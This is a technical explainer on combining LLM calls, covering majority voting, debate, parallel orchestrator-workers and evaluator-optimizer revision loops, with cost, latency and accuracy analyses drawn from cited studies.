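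A method for selecting among sampled answers can only return the right answer if at least one sample contains it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition problems to three open reasoning models and took a majority vote over 16 sampled answers. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 samples was right in 87.7%. A perfect selector would therefore have improved accuracy by only about nine percentage points. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples only 43% of the time.

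### Overriding the majority

Ma and Zhang also tested methods that can produce a new answer. After the vote, the code collected eight more responses and replaced the winner only if at least k of them agreed on a different answer. A replacement can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. If R is the number corrected, D the number spoiled and N the number of cases, then:

change in accuracy = (R − D) / N

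A two-point gain in accuracy could come from correcting two answers in a hundred and making no correct answers wrong, or from correcting ten and making eight wrong. A method that does the latter is riskier, because a slightly different set of questions could turn its gain into a loss.

Asking the same model to reason eight more times corrected a few answers and spoiled a few when k was five or six, and changed none when k was seven or eight. Having the model write eight programs and running them worked better. With k = 5, this corrected 2.81 answers per 100 cases and spoiled 0.67. With k = 6, it corrected 2.59, about 12% of the wrong votes, and spoiled none. When all eight programs had to agree, they replaced answers on only eight different questions, too few to show how reliable unanimity is.

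Taking the eight extra responses from a more accurate helper model corrected up to 9.04 answers per 100 cases, but a developer with access to that model could use it from the start. When the helper's responses overrode answers from the weakest of the three models, the combination scored lower than a vote of the helper's eight responses alone and used 16 more calls. Pairing the two stronger models also showed no clear gain over the better one.

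Another approach is to examine where the samples start to differ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AgentAuditor, which splits each reasoning trace into steps and merges similar steps into a tree. Where the tree branches, a model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch. For the candle query, it would compare 17 × 4 = 68 with 17 × 4 = 58 without having to reread both solutions in full.

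The results on GSM8K show why corrected and spoiled answers need separate counts:

| Method | Right when the majority was right | Right when only a minority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| A model judging whole solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

When the majority is right, the judge makes 10.4% of the answers wrong, and when only a minority is right, it corrects 6.7%. It would beat the vote only if cases with a right minority were more than one and a half times as common as cases with a right majority, which is unlikely on any task worth automating. AgentAuditor matches the vote when there is one case with a right minority for every 24 with a right majority. Its auditing step used 973 tokens per question and the judge used 1,762, both in addition to the tokens for the original answers. The tests used models with three to eight billion parameters.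 AgentAuditor's gain over voting was smaller for the stronger models, and was about half a point on GSM8K for Qwen 7B.

### Debate as a vote with an exchange of answers

In a debate, several model instances first answer the question independently, as in a vote. Each instance then receives the others' answers and writes a new one. After a fixed number of these revision rounds, the code takes a vote. With five instances and two rounds, a debate needs 15 calls, compared with five for a simple vote, and the rounds have to run one after another.

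*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models the exchange mathematically. Each participant's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and the probability that the participant gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. Reading another participant's answer adds one to the weight of that answer.

Suppose every participant starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, and so answers correctly 60% of the time. In each round, a participant reads five answers, including its own. On average three are right and two are wrong, so the expected weights become 9 and 6, and the probability is still 60%. In a single debate, the first answers might be four wrong and one right, which would move everyone towards the wrong answer, but across many debates the movements in each direction cancel out. Choi and colleagues prove that belief in the right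 answer is a martingale through all the rounds, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value.

In this model, the exchange therefore does not increase expected correctness, and any improvement comes from the vote. The experiments mostly support this. Voting on the first answers gives most of the improvement that debate shows over a single participant. Debate can also weaken the final vote, because participants who have read the same answers tend to make the same mistakes.

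The proof assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. If a model can recognise a sound argument, right answers gain more weight than wrong ones, and the probability of a correct answer rises from round to round. Choi and colleagues improved debate by changing the rules to give correct answers more influence. The value of debate's extra calls therefore depends on whether the model can judge arguments better than it can produce them. The same is true of selection with a model as the scorer.

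### Answers that code cannot match

Voting needs a way to tell when two outputs give the same answer. Wang and colleagues limit their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, and say that it could extend to open text only with a good measure of whether two outputs agree. Five replies to the customer with the kettle might all say that the return is possible, but each in different words. Code that compares the text counts five answers with one vote each, and whichever it returns is no better than a single sample.

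The developer can often vote on only part of the output. Each call could return a verdict and a deadline in fixed fields, such as "yes" and "18 April", and another call could write the reply from the winning values. With several fields, the code should count complete records where it can, because taking the most common value in each field separately may produce a record that no sample contained.

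Matching rules that are too strict split the vote for a right answer between "0.5" and "1/2", while rules that are too loose might merge "90 days" with "90 working days" and give a wrong answer extra votes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that unclear matches can turn extra votes into a confident shared error. Outputs with no usable answer need a rule too. If two of three samples reach the output limit before giving an answer, the third wins with a single vote, and the code should probably treat that as a failed vote.

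When no simple rule can match equivalent answers, a model can do it, as in Loo's experiment. This matching step needs testing like any other, and the extra model call adds to the cost of the vote. Even with perfect matching, voting is a poor way to choose among essays, plans and most programs, because many different outputs can be good. The most common plan may just be the most obvious one. Tests or a scorer are more useful for choosing among these samples.

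## Splitting a task among parallel workers

In voting, every parallel call attempts the whole task. Parallel calls can instead each handle a different part of the task, and their outputs must then be combined. The developer either fixes the parts in advance (sectioning) or lets one call choose them for each query (orchestrator-workers).

Suppose the importer from the contract example wants to know which of eight suppliers offers the best terms. With sectioning, the code sends one contract to each of eight calls and passes their reviews to a ninth, which writes the comparison. An orchestrator might instead give two contracts to one worker because they refer to each other, and send another worker to look up exchange rates. In a vote, every call would read all eight contracts and name a supplier.

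### Dividing the work and merging the results

| Stage | Sectioning | Orchestrator-workers | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | Fixed in code | Chosen by the orchestrator for each query | None |
| Context for each call | Its own part and the shared instructions | Whatever the orchestrator passes on | The whole task |
| Execution | All at once | All at once or in several rounds | All at once |
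| Merging | Code or another call joins the parts | The orchestrator combines the results | Code counts the answers |
| Contradictions | A rule set in advance, or the merging call | The orchestrator decides or sends out another worker | The most frequent answer wins |

How a task is split determines how much the workers have to read. If eight workers each review one contract, they read 48,000 tokens in total. If three workers instead review price, delivery and cancellation, each must read all eight contracts, and the total rises to 144,000. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the context each agent needs, not by the type of work.

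A worker normally starts with an empty conversation, so the orchestrator also has to decide what context to pass on. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared three options using the same worker model, tools and instructions. Average accuracy was 86% when workers got no context from earlier work, 84% when they got all of it, and 96% when the orchestrator selected what was relevant. But the paper's scores by difficulty level are consistent with a test of 50 tasks and imply averages of 84%, 84% and 92%, so workers given selected context may have solved only four more tasks.

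If the parts are separate, such as eight rows of a table, ordinary code can join them. Contradictory findings are harder to merge. One worker might report that a supplier's prices exclude delivery, while another finds a clause in a related contract that includes it. Only one worker handled each part, so a majority vote can't resolve the disagreement. Anthropic suggests deferring to the most specialised agent. Having workers return the clause number and wording with each finding also helps, because the merging call can then compare the evidence.

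*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. A judging model rated how well each orchestrator divided the task, delegated the parts and merged the results. Merging got the lowest ratings overall.

### Eight contracts in parallel and in sequence

The wait for a result depends on the slowest worker:

latency = planning + slowest worker + merging

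Sectioning has no planning call, so that term is zero. The cost includes every worker:

cost = planning call + sum of all worker calls + merging call

Each worker call pays for its own part, its output and any context that it shares with the others.

Suppose a model has to review eight contracts and then compare them. It writes 100 tokens a second, and reading time is negligible. Each review takes 1,000 tokens of output, and the final comparison takes 1,500. A single call that reviews the contracts in order writes 9,500 tokens in 95 seconds. With an orchestrator, planning takes 5 seconds, the parallel reviews take 10 and the final comparison takes 15, for a total of 30 seconds.

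| Case | One call | Parallel workers |
|---|---|---|
| All contracts take 10 seconds | 95 s | 5 + 10 + 15 = 30 s |
| One contract takes 60 seconds either way | 145 s | 5 + 60 + 15 = 80 s |
| One worker takes 75 seconds, but only in the parallel version | 95 s | 5 + 75 + 15 = 95 s |
| The merging call has to rewrite all eight reviews first | 95 s | 5 + 10 + 95 = 110 s |

The difficult contract in the second row reduces the speed-up from 3.2 times to 1.8 times, but the time saved is still 65 seconds because the single call has to review that contract too. A slow worker removes the gain only if running in parallel is what makes it slow. For example, its request might wait in the provider's queue, or it might spend a long time searching for a definition that appears in another worker's contract.

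In the last row, the workers used different headings and currencies, so the merging call has to rewrite their reviews before comparing them. A fixed output format would avoid most of that work.

*Orchestra-o1* (2026) compares running the same workers in parallel with running them one after another. Parallel execution is no slower as long as coordinating the workers takes no longer than the combined time of all workers except the slowest (70 seconds in this comparison). This assumes that the subtasks are independent and that no worker changes anything another relies on.

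Speed-ups are usually well below the number of workers. Gao and colleagues measure the speed-up by dividing the total time of all model and tool calls by the elapsed time. In the first row of the table, this gives 100 / 30, or 3.3, with eight workers. Kimi K2.5 kept the most workers running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, with a moderate number, saved the most time. This measure can overstate the speed-up because it counts planning and merging as work that a single agent would also have needed to do.

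A system in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) took 529 seconds when it ran subtasks in parallel and 660 seconds when it ran them serially. The parallel version took 20% less time but used 18% more tokens. It was also more accurate, at 82.3% compared with 76.5%.

### Paying for the shared context

As before, suppose an input token costs 1 unit and an output token costs 5. Every call also needs 2,000 tokens of instructions and purchasing rules. The single call reads 50,000 tokens and writes 9,500, which costs 97,500 units. In the parallel version, the orchestrator costs 4,500 units, the eight workers 104,000 and the merging call 17,500, for a total of 126,000 units, 29% more than the single call.

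Most of the extra 28,500 units come from reading the shared instructions ten times instead of once. The rest come from writing the plan and from the merging call reading the reviews. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's list price, the extra units cost 5.7 cents. If a user is waiting, the 65 seconds saved are worth about 61 cents at the average American wage, which Sun and colleagues used to value waiting time. If the job runs overnight, the extra money is wasted unless accuracy improves.

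Sharing more context quickly becomes expensive. If every worker read all eight contracts in case one referred to another, the total cost would rise to 462,000 units, nearly five times that of the single call. Prompt caching would reduce this to about 142,000 if the first worker started before the others.

### Parts that depend on each other

Parallel workers can save time only when a task can be split into separate parts and the results can be merged. They usually improve accuracy only when the material is also too large for one call to handle well. The eight contracts fit easily into one call. Eighty would come to 480,000 tokens. Some models now accept about a million, but Willison writes in a 2026 guide to coding agents that quality is better below 200,000. Financial analysis can meet these conditions, and Kim and colleagues (2025) measured gains on it, but they also found that errors can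 multiply across agents.

Making a timetable shows what happens when the parts of a task can't be separated. Suppose a school's science, music and sports departments each need its only hall for an hour on open day. The hall is free at 10 a.m., 11 a.m. and 2 p.m. The science teacher can come only at 10, the music teacher at 10 or 11, and the sports teacher at any of the three times.

Suppose an orchestrator has three workers each schedule one department's event in the same hall. It gives each worker the hall's free hours and the availability of that department's teacher. All three workers choose 10 a.m. Each plan satisfies every constraint its worker received, but together they put three events in the hall at once.

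The merging call can detect the clash but may not be able to fix it. If the workers returned only "10 a.m.", its input doesn't show when the teachers are available. Of the six ways to give the three departments different hours, only one works: science at 10, music at 11 and sports at 2.

One remedy is for workers to return every time that would suit them instead of a single choice. Another is to assign the hall in one call that has all the constraints, then have parallel workers plan the events. Voting would also avoid the clash, since each call could use all the constraints to write a complete timetable.

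Programming has the same problem when two workers edit parts of a program that rely on each other. Willison recommends parallel workers for changes to several independent files, and says the speed gain can be significant. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in 2025 that dividing work among agents makes it hard to give each one the context it needs. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, noted that Anthropic's account of its research system, published at about the same time, addresses the same difficulty.

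### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the orchestrator-workers system behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans the search and saves its plan outside the conversation, because the system cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then starts several workers, which search in parallel and return their findings. It can start more if something is missing, and another agent adds the citations at the end.

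One of Anthropic's example tasks is to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* counts 65 such companies, which a single agent would have to look up one after another. The searches barely depend on each other, and code could merge the results into a list. Anthropic reported that running workers and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

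Claude Opus 4 directing Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. This is presumably a relative gain, for example from 40% to 76%.

Anthropic estimated that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so adding workers roughly quadruples a single agent's token use. When Anthropic analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

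These figures suggest that much of the benefit came from doing more work, but they don't show that a single agent could have done as well with more tokens. The variance figure is a correlation, and it comes from a different test than the 90.2% result. A single agent may not be able to use more tokens productively once its context is full, whereas each new worker starts with an empty context.

Willison (2025) had doubted that such systems were worth the complexity, but wrote that Anthropic's account had persuaded him they were. A better model may be a cheaper way to get part of the gain. According to The Decoder, moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. Anthropic said that parallel workers suited few programming tasks at the time, because most had fewer parts that could be done in parallel than research does.

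### A single agent with the same budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with parallel workers under the same limit on reasoning tokens, using questions that require combining several facts. In the parallel version, a planner proposed roughly independent subtasks, the workers split the token budget equally, and another call combined their answers. The table shows average accuracy for four models on two sets of questions.

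| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Parallel subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% |

The parallel version was ahead only with 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning. The single agent also used much less of its allowance.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If C is all the material for a question, Y is the answer and M is the set of messages that the workers write from C, then

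I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The messages cannot reveal more about the answer than the material they came from. An ideal single agent could always write the same messages itself and then draw the same conclusion, so it can do at least as well.

Real models do not use a long or confusing context perfectly, and the theorem allows that workers may help there. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the context and comparing a single agent with a chain of agents. The chain overtook the single agent once random tokens had replaced 70% of the text. The single agent stayed ahead when irrelevant sentences were added instead.

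Their questions are also hard to split among parallel workers, because a worker often needs one fact before it can look up the next. None of the agents had tools, whereas each worker in a research system can find pages that a single agent might not have room for in its context window.

Gao and colleagues tested tasks that come closer to that situation, one of which involves more than 24 documents and over 200,000 tokens per question. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 examples of each task, both alone and as an orchestrator. Orchestration scored higher on six of the eight tasks. The table shows five of the eight, including the two where Haiku did better alone.

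| Task | Haiku alone | Haiku directing workers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about many long documents | 16.1 | 40.4 |
| Filling in a table from web searches | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Writing a long survey from several papers | 26.2 | 40.5 |
| Downloading the right versions of many files | 40.1 | 34.3 |
| Finding the cause of a software failure | 3.2 | 2.0 |

They then had Haiku alone keep revising its work until the run cost as much as the orchestrated version. Its survey-writing score rose from 26.2 to 31.3, so extra spending accounts for about a third of the original gain. The orchestrated version still scored higher on the first three tasks in the table, but not on finding the cause of a software failure.

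This is the best evidence here that dividing a task can help at equal cost. However, the orchestrator could choose workers from six different models, while the single agent was always Haiku, so some of the advantage may come from the other models. The benchmark's larger gaps are even weaker evidence because they compare GPT-5.4 as an orchestrator with much smaller models working alone.

Running workers in parallel did not always improve scores much. With GPT-5.4 coordinating the workers, Gao and colleagues' parallel system scored 38.7 on web searches, while AOrchestra, which runs its workers one after another, scored 38.6. On the long documents, the parallel system led 48.8 to 36.0.

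The best choice can also change with the token budget. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) had models write machine-checked proofs that programs were correct. On its hardest set of problems, an orchestrator that could send out workers to try different approaches led up to about 120,000 tokens per problem, after which a single agent did better. Some proofs needed many rounds of work on one approach, and each decision by the orchestrator risked interrupting that work.

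If a developer does use workers, it is probably better to pay for reasoning in the orchestrator than in the workers. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator with reasoning turned on scored about 23% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, whether its workers had 1.7 billion parameters or 32 billion. Reasoning by the orchestrator added 8% to latency, while reasoning by the workers added 77%. The low scores suggest that the tasks were very hard for all these models, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

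### How delegation fails

A worker with a vague assignment has to infer what its task covers. In an early version of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. According to ZenML's summary, Anthropic responded by giving each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear limits to its task.

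For the eight contracts, a better assignment than the overly vague "review this contract" would be "Find the price per unit in euros, the notice period and any delivery charges, and give the clause number for each. Ignore the other suppliers."

The orchestrator can also start too many workers. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 for a simple query. The company added rules to match effort to difficulty, and BestHub's *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperform Single Agents* reports that simple fact-finding gets one agent and three to ten tool calls. In October 2026, Anthropic advised developers that they can improve quality and lower cost and latency by using fewer subagents and giving the main agent context and tools as it needs them.

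Important information can get lost even when every worker does its job. In an example from Anthropic, one worker reviewing a program finds a login flaw that affects another worker's review of the program's structure. The finding reaches the second worker only if the orchestrator identifies it as relevant and passes it on. Summaries often lose details after several such handoffs.

Large projects make this problem worse. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They worked for 11 days and produced about six billion output tokens, which would cost about $240,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price. Several early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. Columbia DAPLab (2026), whose platform the agents eventually used, adds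 that the agents duplicated work.

The platform, Prove2Me, keeps a shared graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent can use it to choose an unproved statement, search for results that others have proved, and build on them without reading their proofs. Lean, the program that checks the proofs, rejects any part that doesn't fit. Few tasks divide this cleanly or have such a reliable check on the merged result, so the success is weak evidence of how well parallel workers would handle tasks like the school timetable.

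## Loops in which one call evaluates and another revises

An evaluator-optimizer loop allows several attempts at the whole task, whereas a parallel worker usually gets one attempt at its part. Each attempt after the first starts from the previous draft and a list of that draft's faults. The loop improves accuracy only if the revisions correct more wrong answers than they introduce.

### The loop step by step

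Suppose the shop that sells the kettle wants a friendly product description of at most 50 words that states the kettle's capacity and the length of its guarantee.

1. One call writes a draft from the product data.
2. An evaluator compares the draft with each criterion and returns a verdict with feedback, such as "58 words, limit 50; guarantee missing".
3. If the draft passes, the code returns it.
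4. If the loop has reached its limit on rounds, or the latest revisions have made no progress, the code stops. It returns the best draft so far or hands the task to a person.
5. Otherwise, another call receives the product data, the draft and the feedback and writes a revision, which goes back to step 2.

The evaluator can be the same model that wrote the draft, another model, or an external check such as a compiler, a test suite or a database. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the choice between a deterministic check and a model as the critical decision in designing a loop. Ordinary code can count the words in the description and search for the guarantee, with the same result every time. Judging whether the tone is friendly requires a model or a person.

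When a model evaluates its own work, the way the code presents the draft can affect whether the model points out mistakes. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check it. They then presented the same claim, word for word, as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. Llama 3.3 70B never pointed out the wrong arithmetic in its own reasoning, but did so 87% of the time when the claim appeared as a memory. Rates of explicit correction rose significantly in 10 of 12 settings, each with 30 problems. The final answers did not improve in the same way, because models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. A loop needs explicit criticism, though, so developers have some reason to send the draft to the evaluator in a new call, as outside text rather than as the model's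 own reasoning.

A different model may find mistakes that the drafting model would miss when evaluating its own work, but if the different model is better at the task, the developer could also use it to write the draft.

### When another round raises accuracy

Let a be the share of drafts that are right. The repair rate r is the share of wrong drafts that a round makes right, and the damage rate d is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. After one round,

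next accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

The change is (1 − a)r − ad. It is positive only if

a < r / (r + d)

If a round of revision corrects 20% of wrong answers (r) and spoils 10% of right ones (d), it raises accuracy only when accuracy starts below 67%. A model that starts at 70% falls to 69%, because out of every 100 answers the round corrects 6 of the 30 wrong ones and spoils 7 of the 70 right ones. If d is only 2%, the threshold rises to 91%, and a round raises accuracy from 70% to 74.6%.

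Both rates combine finding a fault with acting on it:

r = share of wrong drafts rejected × share of those that the revision fixes

d = share of right drafts rejected × share of those that the revision spoils

Suppose the evaluator rejects half the wrong drafts and the reviser fixes 40% of those. Then r, the share of wrong drafts that get fixed, is 20%. If the evaluator also rejects 20% of right drafts and the reviser spoils half of them, d, the share of right drafts that get spoiled, is 10%. If the evaluator instead rejects only 4% of right drafts, d falls to 2% with the same reviser. An evaluator can also avoid damage by approving everything. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a check in which OLMo 3 7B kept its original answer on almost every problem and had 533 of 1,319 right both before and after.

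The formula becomes less reliable over several rounds because the rates change. Easy faults tend to disappear first, which leaves drafts that the reviser has already failed to fix. For example, in *SEPAL* (2026), a system in which teams of models revise answers after criticism, average accuracy started at 72.6%. The first round turned 6.5% of all answers from wrong to right and 3.2% from right to wrong, so r was about 24% and d about 4%. At constant rates, accuracy would have reached 81% after four rounds. It reached 76.3%, and 89% of the gain came in the first round. On BBH, one of the test sets, the gain shrank from 4.0 points after one round to 3.3 after four.

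### Self-correction without outside help

In 2023, Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which one model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper about how much computation to spend on each question, describes Self-Refine's default version as running for a fixed number of rounds, even if the critic has already approved the answer. Madaan and colleagues' results suggested that a model could improve some of its answers without training or outside information. Later in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way, and that some of the gains in earlier work had come from access to the correct answers.

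Results from 2026 depend heavily on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic problems, hard reasoning questions and word games. Each model answered, then reviewed its answer without tools or outside feedback. The largest gains were on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Finding such values is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. The review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average.

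Zhang tested the same kind of revision with 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 tests on GSM8K's word problems and in 9 of 26 on a causal reasoning benchmark.

The table works out repair and damage rates from the counts and percentages in both papers.

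| Model and task | Accuracy before | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 65% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | 87% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple-choice reasoning) | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Humanity's Last Exam | 16.5% | 19% | 52% | 27% | 23.5% |

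The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still gained 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to begin with. The larger model lost a point. Gemini gained seven points on the exam questions even though it changed more than half of its right answers to wrong ones, which looks more like answering the questions again than checking the first answers.

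Stav and colleagues also compared BBEH subtasks. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easily a model could verify an answer to each subtask, and the gain from review tended to be larger where verification was easier (a correlation of 0.65). Subtasks that scored low on both verifiability and reasoning, such as recommending a film, showed little gain or a loss. In the word game Codenames, Haiku replaced its original clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell. A reviser that changes nearly every draft is probably doing so regardless of the draft's quality, and a developer can see such a high revision rate in the logs without knowing the right answers.

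These gains compare two or three calls with one, not with a vote or a higher reasoning setting at the same cost.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked people and five language models to answer 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions and then reconsider each answer. People's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. The changes in the models' accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.5, and for four of the five, revising was statistically no better than answering again from scratch. Most of the models dated from 2024, but tests with GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern.

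Tao and colleagues argue that this happens because a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about an answer by rereading its own output, which contains no new information about the question. This argument seems too strong. Chain-of-thought doesn't add outside information either, yet it greatly improves accuracy in mathematics. Similarly, a SAT formula already determines which assignments satisfy it, but a model still has to do the computation to find one. The two studies are easier to reconcile if the important difference is how easy an answer is to check. A model may be able to detect a wrong choice in a four-option mathematics question only by solving the problem again, and it may repeat its mistake.

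### Deciding whether to revise

If a review helps on some questions and harms on others, the code could try to predict which questions it will help. Zhang tested gates that use information from the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether to ask for a revision. Such a gate avoids generating some revisions, whereas a rule that chooses between the first answer and the revision has to generate every revision first.

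| Model and task | First answer | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, causal reasoning | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate was clearly useful in the first test. In the second, almost all the improvement came from revision itself, and in the third the gate missed a gain of nearly 28 points. Comparing a gate only with the first answer would hide these last two results. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory, partly because the records don't establish that every gate was tested on different questions from those used to tune it. A developer should therefore measure the two simple policies, never revising and always revising, before building anything more elaborate.

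The wording of the revision request also matters. On BoolQ, Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider the same answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, while more forceful requests to change the answer broke more correct answers than they fixed. "Find the mistake in this answer" is similarly risky because it implies that there is a mistake.

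### Models that receive exact feedback

Even a perfect evaluator helps little if the model cannot act on its feedback. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by having code check the drafts and report every remaining fault. The tasks were to write a text with an exact number of words, to put given words in given places, or to satisfy several limits on sentences. For the kettle description, the equivalent feedback would be "58 words, target 50, delete 8; guarantee missing". Each of the 19 models could make up to eight revisions.

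Success rates averaged over the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Among the other models, size did not reliably predict success. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the 70B version and 56.0% for Qwen3 32B.

When Llama 8B and GLM-4 9B both started from the same drafts by GLM, Llama met the exact-length target 85.4% of the time and GLM 8.3%, so better first drafts do not explain Llama's advantage. Some models barely responded to the feedback. In a separate test of single revisions, Qwen3 30B's median change in length was zero for requests that ranged from deleting 10 words to adding 20.

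Acting on precise feedback about simple constraints is a nearly solved problem for the strongest current models. A developer who uses a small model to save money should test it as a reviser, because drafting ability is a poor predictor of revising ability. Training can also improve revision. In *Write, Execute, Refine* by Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model revised the written instructions that guide another agent. Training the reviser, with the loop unchanged, raised the agent's success rates on two benchmarks by 10.0 and 12.5 points.

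Small models also struggle to write useful feedback. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong solutions and the correct answers. The models had to write a hint that did not reveal the answer, then use it to try the question again. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains. Many hints were too general or contained errors in logic. Because the models retried only questions they had got wrong, the test could not show whether hints would turn correct answers into wrong ones, so a real loop might do worse.

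### Loops with a compiler or a database

External checks can make loops much more effective because they add information the model did not have. *ATLAS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a different system from the ATLAS above, turns compiled programs back into LLVM IR, the intermediate code that a compiler works on. One agent writes a draft. A second reads the error messages from the compiler tools and proposes specific repairs, and a third applies them and runs the checks again. When tests are available, the system also runs the program.

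The table shows the share of programs that passed all test cases for each limit on the number of rounds. The last column is the net share of remaining failures that each extra round removed.

| Limit on rounds | Programs that passed | Remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.9% | – |
| 1 | 78.4% | 50% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 45% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 32% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 17% |
| 5 | 94.5% | 18% |
| 6 | 94.8% | 5% |
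| 7 | 95.0% | 4% |

The loop stops once a draft passes its checks, so it rarely breaks a working program. The repair rate still falls from half to almost nothing, and Zhu and colleagues set the default limit at five rounds. These figures are for Gemini 3. The complete system, including retrieval of similar examples, reached only 42.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 37.9% with GPT-4o, so the same checks helped some models much more than others.

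Passing tests is weaker evidence of correctness if the same tests guided the repairs, because the revised program can pass them and still fail on other inputs. Developers can get stronger evidence by keeping some tests out of the loop and using them only to score the final program.

Database queries are harder to check because a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, can run without an error and still answer the wrong question. Mohr, Gandarela and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation*, therefore run the query and also have a model judge whether it matches the request. The critic identifies which stage of writing the query went wrong, and the system revises the instructions for that stage.

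On the Spider benchmark, three rounds raised GPT-5's score from about 85% to 95% and DeepSeek-R1 32B's from 72.4% to 89.5%. After that, the strongest models levelled off or slipped slightly, while Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B lost five to eight points between the third and sixth rounds. Mohr and colleagues found cases in which an early round introduced a nonexistent table or condition and later rounds refined the mistake instead of removing it.

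More specific feedback improved the results. With GPT-4o on Spider, accuracy was 93.8% when the feedback named the faulty part and 90.7% when the feedback was coarse. The specific feedback also took more rounds, with an average of 3.1 compared with 2.3.

### Evaluations that stop on the correct answer

Some evaluations give the loop information it would not have in deployment. Jian, Dong and Özsu (2025), in *INTERACSPARQL*, describe a system that revises queries in SPARQL, a language for searching networks of linked facts. To find the best limit on rounds, they ran the loop with limits of one, five and ten, and stopped early whenever the query matched the correct one. A deployed system has no correct query to compare with.

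Stopping this way removes all damage to right answers, because a right answer never goes through another round. The formula for the next round becomes

next accuracy = a + (1 − a)r

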